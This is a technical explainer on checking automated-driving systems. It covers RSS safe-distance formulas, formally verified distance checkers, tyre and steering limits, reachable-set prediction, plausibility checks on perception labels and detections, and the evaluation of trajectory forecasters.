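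Several of the methods already described can check a translation, whoever produced it. Software can test whether the formula is grammatical, whether every predicate has a definition, and whether two rules contradict each other. If a rule has separate versions for compliance and violation, it can also look for scenes in which both are true, which would reveal a mistake. Testing the formula on hand-made scenes that should pass or fail can catch errors of meaning such as the single blink, and running it on recorded traffic can show whether it flags nearly everyone. A lawyer still has to compare the restated rule with the law, because a formula can pass all the other tests and still express the wrong rule.

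In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions, and a separate verification step checks them against hand-written rules, including R_G1. The developers left the traffic rules out of the model's prompt because the model might interpret them in more than one way.

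## Setting physical limits: stopping distance, vehicle dynamics and reachable space

The safe-distance rule R_G1 needs a formula for the required distance, and a widely used one comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first rule gives the required distance to the vehicle ahead.

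### The stopping-distance formula

An ego vehicle follows a lead car in a straight lane, and neither ever reverses. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the ego vehicle is accelerating at that moment and keeps accelerating until it reacts. Here, *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *u* is the lead car's speed, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it can guarantee afterwards, and *c* is the hardest braking expected of the lead car.

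During the response time the ego vehicle covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then needs (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The lead car covers *u*²/(2*c*) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the ego vehicle covers 31 metres before it brakes and 128 metres while braking from 32 m/s, and the lead car covers 56 metres. The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres.

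### Choosing the parameters

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Ego vehicle guarantees 6 m/s² of braking instead of 4 | 60 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 79 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 86 m |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 114 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 159 m |

The ego vehicle's guaranteed braking strongly affects the required gap, and there is a commercial reason to set it high, since a higher value permits shorter gaps. With 5-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,000 vehicles an hour at gaps of 103 metres and about 1,650 at gaps of 60 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a large gap. But suppose a developer enters 6 m/s² and the car manages only 4 m/s² on a wet day with worn tyres. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle, following at 60 metres,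 hits it at about 66 km/h. The value should therefore be the braking the vehicle can achieve in the worst conditions its operational design domain allows, which is lower than the figure from a dry test track.

At the same speed, Maierhofer and colleagues' parameters gave a safe distance of only 11 metres, so saying that a vehicle "keeps the safe distance" means little without the parameter values.

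Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. Regulators have set a few of them. The engineering standards body IEEE (2022) quotes a German rule that allows an automated vehicle to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A developer whose guarantee depends on braking at 6 m/s² is therefore relying on emergency braking.

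RSS has a second formula for cars approaching each other, in which both must be able to stop before they meet. It requires harder braking from the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the oncoming lane, passing the stopped van from the previous section at 5 m/s, and a car approaches at 14 m/s (50 km/h). With the same response time and acceleration, and with braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the other car, they need 57 metres between them.

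### From a safe gap to a proof

The formula covers one braking manoeuvre. To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require a "proper response" whenever the gap falls below the safe distance. The ego vehicle may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still and the gap is unsafe, it must not move off.

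The proof is by induction. The drive starts with a safe gap. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe, and at the moment it does, the gap still equals the safe distance. That distance is defined so that the proper response then leads to a safe gap or a standstill without contact, after which the same argument applies again. The check therefore only has to cover the present moment. It can also treat each neighbouring vehicle separately and apply the strictest of the resulting limits.

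*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) proves that no collision happens if every vehicle follows the RSS rules, but it assumes that every vehicle does follow them. This assumption covers everything inside the vehicle, including any learned network, so the proof is not evidence that a particular driving function obeys the rules.

RSS is meant to guarantee only that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision. The vehicle can still be hit, for example when it has traffic on all sides on a motorway and a neighbouring car steers into it.

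### A distance checker verified in Isabelle

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, and so can a program based on it. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They distinguished three cases by where the ego vehicle would stop under emergency braking. If it would stop short of the lead car's present position, no collision can occur. If it would stop at or beyond the lead car's own stopping point, a collision is certain. If it would stop between the two, it could still hit the lead car while both are moving.

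The RSS formula misses this last kind of collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the lead car's maximum braking exceeds the braking the ego vehicle guarantees, so the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², is 7 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². If both brake fully with no reaction time, their stopping distances are 56.25 and 50 metres. The formula therefore requires only 6.25 metres, and the 7-metre gap passes the check, but the car hits the lorry after 0.84 seconds. The correct minimum, from the third case, is the squared speed difference divided by twice the braking difference, or 12.5 metres.

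Rizaldi and colleagues proved their checker sound and complete, meaning it accepts a gap exactly when no collision can follow in their model. They then used Isabelle to generate the program from the verified definitions, so no programmer had to retype the formulas and risk introducing errors.

The model accepted 99.74% of 3.9 million data points from a Californian motorway. This is weak evidence that the drivers kept a good distance, because the model used a reaction time of zero and equal braking for all cars. Under those assumptions, two cars travelling at the same speed need no gap.

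A second version takes a range for each measurement and accepts a gap only if it can prove that the gap is safe for every value in the range. At the largest uncertainty tested, the acceptance rate fell to 90.92%. A rejection means only that this version could not prove the gap safe, so an engineer should not count it as a violation.

The current Isabelle proof, which Rizaldi and Immler (2026) maintain under the same title, includes a reaction time. During that time the ego vehicle holds its speed, whereas in RSS it may accelerate. With the numbers from the first example, this checker requires 86 metres and RSS requires 103. A gap of 95 metres therefore passes this checker and fails RSS, even though both have correct formal proofs.

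*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to extend machine-checked proof to the RSS rule itself, including the controller's choices and the continuous motion of the cars. A translation that preserves the proof then turns the model into Python code for simulation.

### What tyres and steering allow

The distance formula takes the braking rates as given, but they depend on the tyres. A tyre can push against the road with a force of at most *μ* times the load on it, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. On a level road, this limits the car's total horizontal acceleration to *μg*, where *g* = 9.8 m/s². Rizaldi and colleagues took *μ* = 0.8 for cars on a dry road, which gives 7.84 m/s², and 0.7 for lorries and buses.

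Braking and cornering share this limit. A car at speed *v* in a curve of radius *R* needs a lateral acceleration of *v*²/*R*, which leaves at most √((*μg*)² − (*v*²/*R*)²) for braking. In a curve with a 50-metre radius, this gives:

| Speed | Lateral acceleration needed | Dry road (*μ* = 0.8) | Wet road (*μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 4.5 m/s² | possible, with 6.4 m/s² left for braking | possible, with 1.9 m/s² left for braking |
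| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 8.0 m/s² | impossible | impossible |

A plausibility check can reject any planned or forecast trajectory that takes this curve at 20 m/s. At 15 m/s on the wet road, the car can hold the curve, so the trajectory passes a friction check. It may also pass a distance check that assumes 4 m/s² of braking, although the tyres can't deliver that much while cornering. The distance check should therefore use the braking still available while cornering.

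Steering also limits how tightly a car can turn. The simple bicycle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. The turning radius is then *R* = *L*/tan *δ*, where *L* is the distance between the axles and *δ* is the steering angle. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a maximum steering angle of 35° can't turn with a radius below 4 metres at any speed. The 50-metre curve needs a steering angle of only about 3°. On a dry road, steering determines this car's tightest turn up to about 20 km/h, and friction does above that.

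Combining the two limits gives the largest safe steering angle *δ* at speed *v*, for which tan *δ* equals *L* times the permitted lateral acceleration, divided by *v*². Doubling the speed therefore cuts the maximum tan *δ* to a quarter. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) limits a learned driver's steering commands in this way, but never lowers the cap below a set minimum. At high enough speeds, the guard therefore permits more lateral acceleration than its stated limit.

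Applying these limits to a trajectory means calculating acceleration from a list of positions, which amplifies noise. If the points are 0.1 seconds apart, moving a single point by 5 centimetres changes the calculated acceleration there by 10 m/s², more than the tyres can produce. Engineers therefore smooth the trajectory first or allow a tolerance, and they usually choose the amount of smoothing or tolerance from recorded data.

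### Friction, slope and uncertainty

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how well the RSS formula works on real roads. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the study and employed Weast, so the criticism came partly from RSS's own backers. Koopman et al. found that the formula misses the mid-braking collision and extended it to cover that case, with the response time included, but most of their objections concern the formula's input values.

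On a downhill road at angle *θ*, for example, a car can brake at no more than *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*). On a 10% gradient with *μ* = 0.5, the limit is 3.9 m/s², compared with 4.9 m/s² on level road. On ice with *μ* = 0.1, the limit falls to zero, so the car can't slow down and no following distance is long enough.

Friction can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes in cleared wheel tracks while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice. The lead car may also have better brakes or tyres than the formula allows for, or may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than it could by braking. In addition, there is always some probability, however small, of a run of bad sensor readings, which a strict proof cannot account for.

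Assuming the worst case everywhere would require impractically long following distances. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. If the ego vehicle is on ice and the lead car has excellent grip, the safe distance is 727 metres. If both brake well, it is about 40 metres. If the ego vehicle brakes strongly and the lead car brakes weakly, it is 1.4 metres, whereas the original RSS formula would give zero.

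They propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller domains, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "hill with possible ice", each with its own bounds on braking. Engineers can then prove that the distance is safe within each domain. On the road, the vehicle estimates which domain it is in from evidence such as temperature, recent rain and the map. It might switch to the ice settings before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no sensor has detected ice.

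They concede that this may look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere. It has a practical advantage, because testers can measure how often the vehicle picks the wrong domain but can't measure a vague doubt about a proof. However, the estimator becomes critical to safety. If it reports good grip when the ego vehicle is on ice, the vehicle keeps a distance of about 40 metres when it needs nearly 700. If the estimator is a learned network, the check depends on training data again.

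Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They allow different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, and state that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. Koopman and colleagues' objections do not refute the theorem except in that braking case, but they show how much work remains to establish that its assumptions hold.

### The space another road user could reach

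The distance formulas handle two cars in one lane. At a junction, another road user can go several ways, so a check may need to consider their reachable set. This is the set of all positions they could occupy at a given time under stated limits on their motion.

The simplest version limits only acceleration. If a car can accelerate at up to *A* in any direction, then after *t* seconds it must be within ½*At*² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The radius of this circle grows with the square of time, so its area grows with the fourth power. For a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), with *A* = 8 m/s²:

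| Time | Radius | Area, physics only | Stretch of lane, with traffic rules | Area, with traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 50 m² | 10 to 14 m ahead | 14 m² |
| 2 s | 16 m | 804 m² | 12 to 28 m ahead | 55 m² |
| 3 s | 36 m | 4,072 m² | 12 to 42 m ahead | 104 m² |

These figures are for the car's centre, and a real check adds the car's length and width. After three seconds the circle covers more than half a football pitch, and a vehicle that had to avoid the whole circle could hardly drive in a city.

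The circle is also larger than the true reachable set. At three seconds it includes points only 6 metres ahead, although a car braking at 8 m/s² would stop after about 12 metres and would have to reverse to reach them. This over-approximation is deliberate. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so engineers use simple shapes that certainly contain them. The overlap of two such shapes also contains the true set, so a check can combine several crude models into a tighter one.

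Traffic rules shrink the set much further. The last two columns assume that the driver stays in a 3.5-metre lane, does not reverse and keeps to a limit of 50 km/h. These rules cut the area at three seconds by about 97%, but drivers can break them. Koschi and Althoff's prediction tool, *SPOT*, combines physical limits with traffic rules in this way. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT* page, the tool drops an assumption for a road user as soon as it detects that they have violated it. For instance, if an oncoming car crosses the centre line, its predicted space spreads into the ego vehicle's lane, which leaves the ego vehicle less room to plan in.

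This widening starts only after the violation. Suppose an oncoming car is driving a metre from the centre line and swerves towards it with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². It reaches the line in 0.7 seconds, and until then the check predicts that it will stay in its lane. At a combined speed of 28 m/s, the two cars get 20 metres closer in that time.

Magdici and Althoff state the resulting guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision if its planned space never overlaps any of the predicted spaces. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that these predictions leave out behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame, so the ego vehicle could still be involved in a collision it did not cause. The same paper limits the guarantee to the next one or two seconds, so a vehicle also needs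 a fallback manoeuvre for the time after that.

The guarantee also depends on the check accounting for every nearby road user. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) therefore includes road users who could be hidden from view, for example behind a parked van. This protects against blocked sight lines, but not against a perception network that misses a cyclist in plain view.

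Over-approximating the states that other road users could reach is cautious, but doing the same for the ego vehicle can overstate its safe options. *SanDRA* accepts a proposed action if the over-approximated set of states the ego vehicle could reach safely never becomes empty. An empty set proves that no safe manoeuvre of that kind exists. A non-empty set doesn't guarantee that there is one, so a planner still has to find an actual trajectory.

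Some researchers try to shrink the reachable sets by using a road user's behaviour. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) replaces worst-case assumptions with a behaviour-aware set of control inputs and propagates it around an expected trajectory. The smaller sets leave more room to drive, but a driver who suddenly behaves differently may move outside them, so such a set is closer to a forecast than to a physical limit.

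### Agreeing on what to assume: IEEE 2846

RSS and reachable sets both need assumed limits on how other road users will behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, lists the limits a developer has to consider in each of its common scenarios. When the automated vehicle is following another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian near a crossing, the list includes a maximum speed. The assumptions have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

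The scenarios specify the quantities but not their values, and published measurements vary widely. IEEE's overview lists maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for people crossing a junction illegally, and 12.4 m/s for a running pedestrian, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. In three seconds, these speeds cover 5, 14 and 37 metres. The lowest value is too low to account for a child running after a ball, but the highest would require a vehicle to allow for anyone on the pavement within 37 metres stepping into its path.

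IEEE (2024) followed with IEEE 3321, a recommended practice for choosing and validating such values. Deciding whether behaviour has a "measurable rate of occurrence" usually requires traffic recordings, so a limit that looks physical may be a percentile from a data set. An assessor should ask which data set the limit came from and how often people in it exceeded that limit.

The standard answers only part of Koopman and colleagues' criticism. It requires developers to address their assumptions about other road users, but IEEE's working group says the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. Two developers can both comply while one assumes a pedestrian speed of 2 m/s and the other 4.6 m/s, so an assessor needs the values as well as the claim of compliance.

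## Checking what the perception network reports

The rules and formulas in the last two sections all take a list of objects as input. R_G1 can evaluate the gap to the car ahead correctly only if that car exists and is at its listed position.

A perception network can report an object that is not there, give a real object the wrong label or position, or miss it. A false object can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. A missed object is harder to deal with because it leaves no bounding box to check against physics and geometry.

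### Four tests for a detected car

*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022), a paper from KI Wissen, presents a check for false car detections. The network tested, MonoRUn, estimates a 3D box for each car from a camera image. The check compares each box with lidar points and the image, and computes four "energies". An energy is zero if the box fits a piece of prior knowledge perfectly, and grows as the fit gets worse.

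Two of the energies rest on the fact that cars stand on the road. The checker fits a flat plane to the ground. For a box of height *h* whose centre is at height *z*, above a point where the plane has height *g*:

height energy = (*z* − *h*/2 − *g*)²

The box should also be upright. If *θ* is the angle between its vertical axis and the perpendicular to the ground:

tilt energy = (1 − cos *θ*)²

Suppose a box is 1.5 metres tall and its centre is 1.25 metres above a flat road. Its underside is then 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 metres above the road, which gives a height energy of 0.25. The checker rejects a box at this stage if the energy exceeds 0.5, so a car floating half a metre in the air passes:

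| Box | Height energy | Tilt energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, upright | 0 | 0 | passes |
| 0.5 m above the road, upright | 0.25 | 0 | passes |
| 0.8 m above the road, upright | 0.64 | 0 | rejected |
| Centre at the normal height, tilted by 45° | 0 | 0.09 | passes |
| Centre at the normal height, tilted by 90° | 0 | 1 | rejected |

The height term alone rejects a box only if it floats more than 71 centimetres up, and the tilt term alone only if it tilts by more than 73 degrees. The published procedure multiplies the height term by 5, which would raise the floating box's energy to 1.25, but it applies the weights only after this first test. Anyone who reuses the check should first convert its threshold into metres and degrees.

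The third energy measures how well a car shape fits the lidar points inside the box. The checker starts from the average car shape in ShapeNet, a collection of computer-drawn models. An optimiser then shifts, turns and reshapes it until its surface is as close to the points as possible. For the fourth energy, the checker projects the fitted shape into the camera image and compares it with the outline that a second network, Mask R-CNN, draws around the car.

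The optimiser runs twice because a lorry that MonoRUn has mislabelled as a car can sometimes pass as one after enough reshaping. The first run gives most weight to how well the object fits the lidar data, and the second to whether it stands on the road. A real car's fit hardly changes in the second run, but a lorry's should get worse, raising the energy and revealing that the label is wrong.

### How well the energy check works

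Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 using a synthetic data set. They took boxes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and randomly displaced some of them to create an even mix of true and false detections. The threshold removed most of the false ones. But random displacements may not resemble a detector's actual errors, so the best threshold for a real network could be different.

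They then tested the checker on MonoRUn's output for KITTI, another public data set. They report that average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, rose "by a wide margin", but they show the result only as curves and do not say how many false or real cars the checker removed. They also report fewer missed cars. Rejecting boxes cannot reduce the number of missed cars, so any such gain presumably comes from the optimiser moving badly placed boxes onto their cars.

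In the failure cases shown in the paper, sensor noise and motion distorted the lidar points and the checker rejected real cars. Such false alarms are dangerous because deleting the box turns a detected car into a missed one. The checker also rejects a box if it contains too few lidar points or if Mask R-CNN draws no outline there. Hills could cause trouble too. If the road starts to climb at 5% ten metres ahead, a car 30 metres away stands a metre above the flat plane and gets a height energy of 1. On board, it would be safer to treat a rejected box as a possible obstacle until another sensor shows the space is empty.

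The check takes 680 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor, and fitting the shape accounts for about 70% of that. A vehicle at 20 m/s covers nearly 14 metres in this time, and checking ten cars one after another would take about seven seconds. The check also covers only 30 metres ahead, less than the 40 metres required to stop from 72 km/h on the wet road in the first section. Graphics processors could speed it up, but for now it is better suited to testing before release than to use on board. The two ground terms require little arithmetic and could run in the vehicle.

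Only the ground rules are data-independent, although they use a threshold tuned on nuScenes and a plane measured by lidar. The car shapes come from a collection of models, and developers have to retrain Mask R-CNN for each operational design domain. Mask R-CNN also uses the same camera image as MonoRUn, so both could mistake a reflection for a car. The lidar comparison protects better against that kind of error.

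### Labels that contradict each other

A box can be in the right place and still have impossible labels. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical requirements for 22 driving videos. Each box has labels for the road user, its actions and its location, chosen from a list of 41. Of the requirements, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as a traffic light being both red and green. Another 27 have the form "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to be labelled as a road user or traffic light, and everything except traffic lights to have a location. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses these requirements in training, gives the further example that a traffic light cannot turn left.

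Together, the requirements allow only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every hand-labelled box satisfied, so labelled data still influenced the list. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the ego vehicle at the same time, because some incorrect labels violated it. For a plausibility check, it would be better to correct the labels and keep the rule.

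Six video detectors that were among the best of the time violated at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions at every confidence threshold tested, and the share reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9. These figures overstate how often the predicted labels contradicted each other. At a threshold of 0.9 a network reports few labels, and a prediction with no labels violates exactly two requirements, the ones that demand a road user and a location. The average prediction also violated about two, so missing labels probably caused many of the violations. But all six detectors also produced real contradictions, such as lights labelled both red and green.

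Software can repair such labels in about a millisecond. Repairs that changed as few labels as possible made all six detectors slightly less accurate. When the repair took into account how reliable the network was on each label, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Using the requirements in both training and repair raised the best detector's average precision from 30.8% to 31.8%.

Removing every contradiction improved accuracy very little. A network that reports a red light as green, and only green, still satisfies all 243 requirements. Testers should count contradictions before any repair, because the repair removes them all.

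### Reporting several possible labels

When a network's prediction is uncertain, it can report a set of possible labels instead of one. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, conformal prediction. Developers score each labelled calibration example as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off.

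If the cut-off is 0.8, the network reports every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For a road user given 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist and 0.10 for motorbike, the reported set contains pedestrian and cyclist. Such sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, if new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. This guarantee therefore does not extend to snow if the calibration was done in summer.

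Separate sets for road user, location and action can still contradict each other. *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments* (Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues, 2025) refines them with a knowledge graph, which records how labels across tasks are related. The method uses the set for one task to narrow the others. For example, if the road user is a car or a bus, the method can remove "pushing an object" from the possible actions. On the ROAD videos and a related set of Waymo recordings, the refinement reduced uncertainty by up to 80% and increased consistency by up to 30%, while keeping the guaranteed coverage. These figures are the best cases, so typical gains were presumably smaller.

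Errors in the knowledge weaken the guarantee. Bortolotti and colleagues show that if a set has 90% coverage and the rules preserve the right answer 95% of the time, a second set derived from it is guaranteed only 85.5% coverage (0.90 × 0.95). Combining labels also weakens the guarantee. If the sets for road user, location and action each have 90% coverage, all three are guaranteed to be right at once only 70% of the time.

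When an object has several possible labels, a later check can assume the worst one. If the labels are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", for example, the check would compute the object's reachable set using the cyclist's higher speed.

### Correcting a traffic light from what other drivers do

Other drivers' behaviour can reveal that a label is wrong even when it is consistent. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote logical rules that use this behaviour to check labels. One rule infers a red light if the first vehicle at the light is standing still, and another does so if a group of vehicles is driving across the junction. If the rules and the network disagree, the system uses the rules' answer.

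The test used eight recordings from four towns in CARLA, a driving simulator. The rules raised accuracy by 5 to 56 percentage points, but the network they corrected was poor. It only had to decide whether a red light applied to the ego vehicle, and in five recordings it was right less than half the time. In the recording with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 26% to 81%. The precision and recall for that recording imply that the light was red in about 81% of the frames, so a program that always answered "red" would have done almost as well.

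In a second experiment, the rules ran only when the network's uncertainty was high. Accuracy on images with added noise rose from 61–79% to 83–96%, which suggests that a vehicle does not need to run the rules all the time.

The rules can also introduce errors. Just after a light turns green, the cars ahead are still standing, and Kimbrell and colleagues excluded those frames when they assessed the rules separately. If several drivers run a red light, the rules might replace a correct "red" with "green". A cautious design would let the rules add a red light but never remove one. The rules also depend on data, because learned networks supply the positions and manoeuvres of the other vehicles.

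### Objects the network never reports

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured how often CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, misses road users in the area up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one in 918 of 6,019 nuScenes frames (15%), counting as missed any road user it placed more than 3 metres from its true position.

A trained monitor used the detector's internal signals to recognise frames in which the detector had missed an object. When set to catch 95% of these frames, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the others. In 1,000 frames, that means about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones. A frame that raises an alarm therefore has an 18% chance of containing a miss, compared with 15% for a frame picked at random. The detector's own confidence was even less useful, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects,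 and so more confident detections.

A second detector that works differently can do more. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives strict limits for a classical lidar algorithm, which needs no training. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With made-up values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, it would detect anything at least 50 centimetres tall up to 30 metres away. A vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² could then drive at up to 17 m/s (62 km/h) and still stop in time, ignoring reaction time.

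*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses this algorithm to overrule a learned network that has missed an obstacle. The algorithm detects obstacles without classifying them, so later rules cannot use its output to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked van. If the learned network uses the same lidar, dirt on the sensor could make both fail, a common-cause failure that raises the overall risk.

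Missed objects can also show up as tracks that end for no apparent reason. If perception loses a pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s, the pedestrian must still be within 2 metres of the last known position one second later. Unless a sensor shows that this area is empty, the planner should keep the pedestrian on its list. This helps with intermittent detections, but not with a pedestrian the network never detected. It can also keep a false object on the list longer.

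In their survey, Manas and colleagues describe a method that uses a knowledge graph of the scene to infer objects that no sensor has reported. Its first prediction is correct 87% of the time, so it is useful for deciding what to look for, but it cannot show that a road is clear.

Kimbrell and colleagues look for groups of vehicles that change lanes at about the same place. If no junction explains this, their program infers an obstacle. In four simulated recordings, the program correctly reported an obstacle in every frame, while the perception network alone found it in 23% to 93% of frames. Every frame contained an obstacle, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%.

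A harder test used animals that were absent from the training data and appeared in only a few frames. The network detected none of them. With the rules switched on whenever the network's uncertainty was high, the system detected 29% of the animals in one town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. Rules about other drivers do not help on an empty road, where the ego vehicle may be the first to reach the animal.

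## Checking forecasts of other road users

A correct object list gives the current positions of other road users, but the ego vehicle also has to plan for where they could be in a few seconds. A trajectory forecaster predicts this from their recent movement and, usually, a map. A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so most forecasters output several possible paths, each with a probability. In Argoverse, a widely used public benchmark of city driving, the forecaster receives two seconds of movement and predicts the next three seconds as 30 points, one every tenth of a second.

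### Accurate forecasts that no car could follow

Developers normally score a forecast by its distance from the path the road user actually took. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2021) uses the three standard measures. The average error is the mean distance between the predicted and recorded points, and the final error is the distance at the last point. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which no forecast ends within 2 metres of the recorded endpoint. When a model predicts six paths, both errors are measured only on the path that ends closest to the recorded endpoint.

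The other five paths therefore have no effect on these errors. Suppose one forecast ends half a metre from where the car went, and the other five cross a front garden. The final error is 0.5 metres, an excellent score, although five of the six forecasts the planner receives are absurd. Drivable-area compliance detects this problem. If a forecaster makes *a* forecasts and *b* of them leave the road, its compliance is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, which here is 1/6, or about 0.17.

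Distance scores also capture little of a path's shape. LaneGCN, one of the best forecasters of its time, had a final error of 1.36 metres with six forecasts. Yet Song and colleagues found that 16.5% of its forecasts contained a turn with a radius below 3 metres; an ordinary saloon car needs 4.5 to 6 metres. A much simpler method, which assumes that every car keeps its current velocity, produced no impossible turns but missed the endpoint in 83% of scenes.

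Some of the impossible turns are probably noise, because small position errors distort a calculated turning radius just as they distort a calculated acceleration. Recorded paths have the same problem. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested paths from the newer Argoverse 2 against a maximum acceleration of 8 m/s² and a minimum turning radius of 3.3 metres. It found that 89% of the forecasts from a network called HPTR broke at least one limit, but so did 29% of the recorded paths. Real cars drove the recorded paths, so nearly all of those 29% must be false alarms. A tester should therefore run any such check on recorded paths first.

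### What happens when the road bends

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested whether forecasters use the map. They bent the road in Argoverse scenes into a single turn, a double turn or a ripple, starting 5 metres ahead of the car. In one example, the road turns by about 31 degrees within 10 metres. They moved the other vehicles along with the road, and slowed the car where it would have been too fast for the sharpest bend. For each scene and forecaster, they tried 60 bends and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road.

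| Forecaster | Scenes with an off-road forecast, original road | Same scenes, worst bend |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based model that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model's result shows that a car could have driven these roads. The other figures are worst cases, because a scene counts as a failure if the forecast leaves the road on any of the 60 bends. The failure rate would be lower on a randomly chosen bend, and with the gentlest bends, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in only 8% of scenes. But the test was lenient in counting only one forecast per scene. This was the most probable path for LaneGCN and the path closest to the true one for the other two.

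Bahari and colleagues suspect that the forecasting models rely too much on past movement. In most training scenes, a car's next three seconds of movement can largely be predicted from its last two, so a network can score well while making little use of the map. They also searched street maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads that resembled their bent ones, and found real places where LaneGCN's forecast left the road. Retraining LaneGCN on bent roads cut its failure rate from 66% to 46% without making it less accurate on the original scenes.

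The forecasters also tended to fail in the same scenes. WIMP's forecasts left the road in 61% of the scenes where LaneGCN had failed, almost as often as in scenes chosen to make WIMP itself fail. A second learned forecaster would therefore be a poor check on the first.

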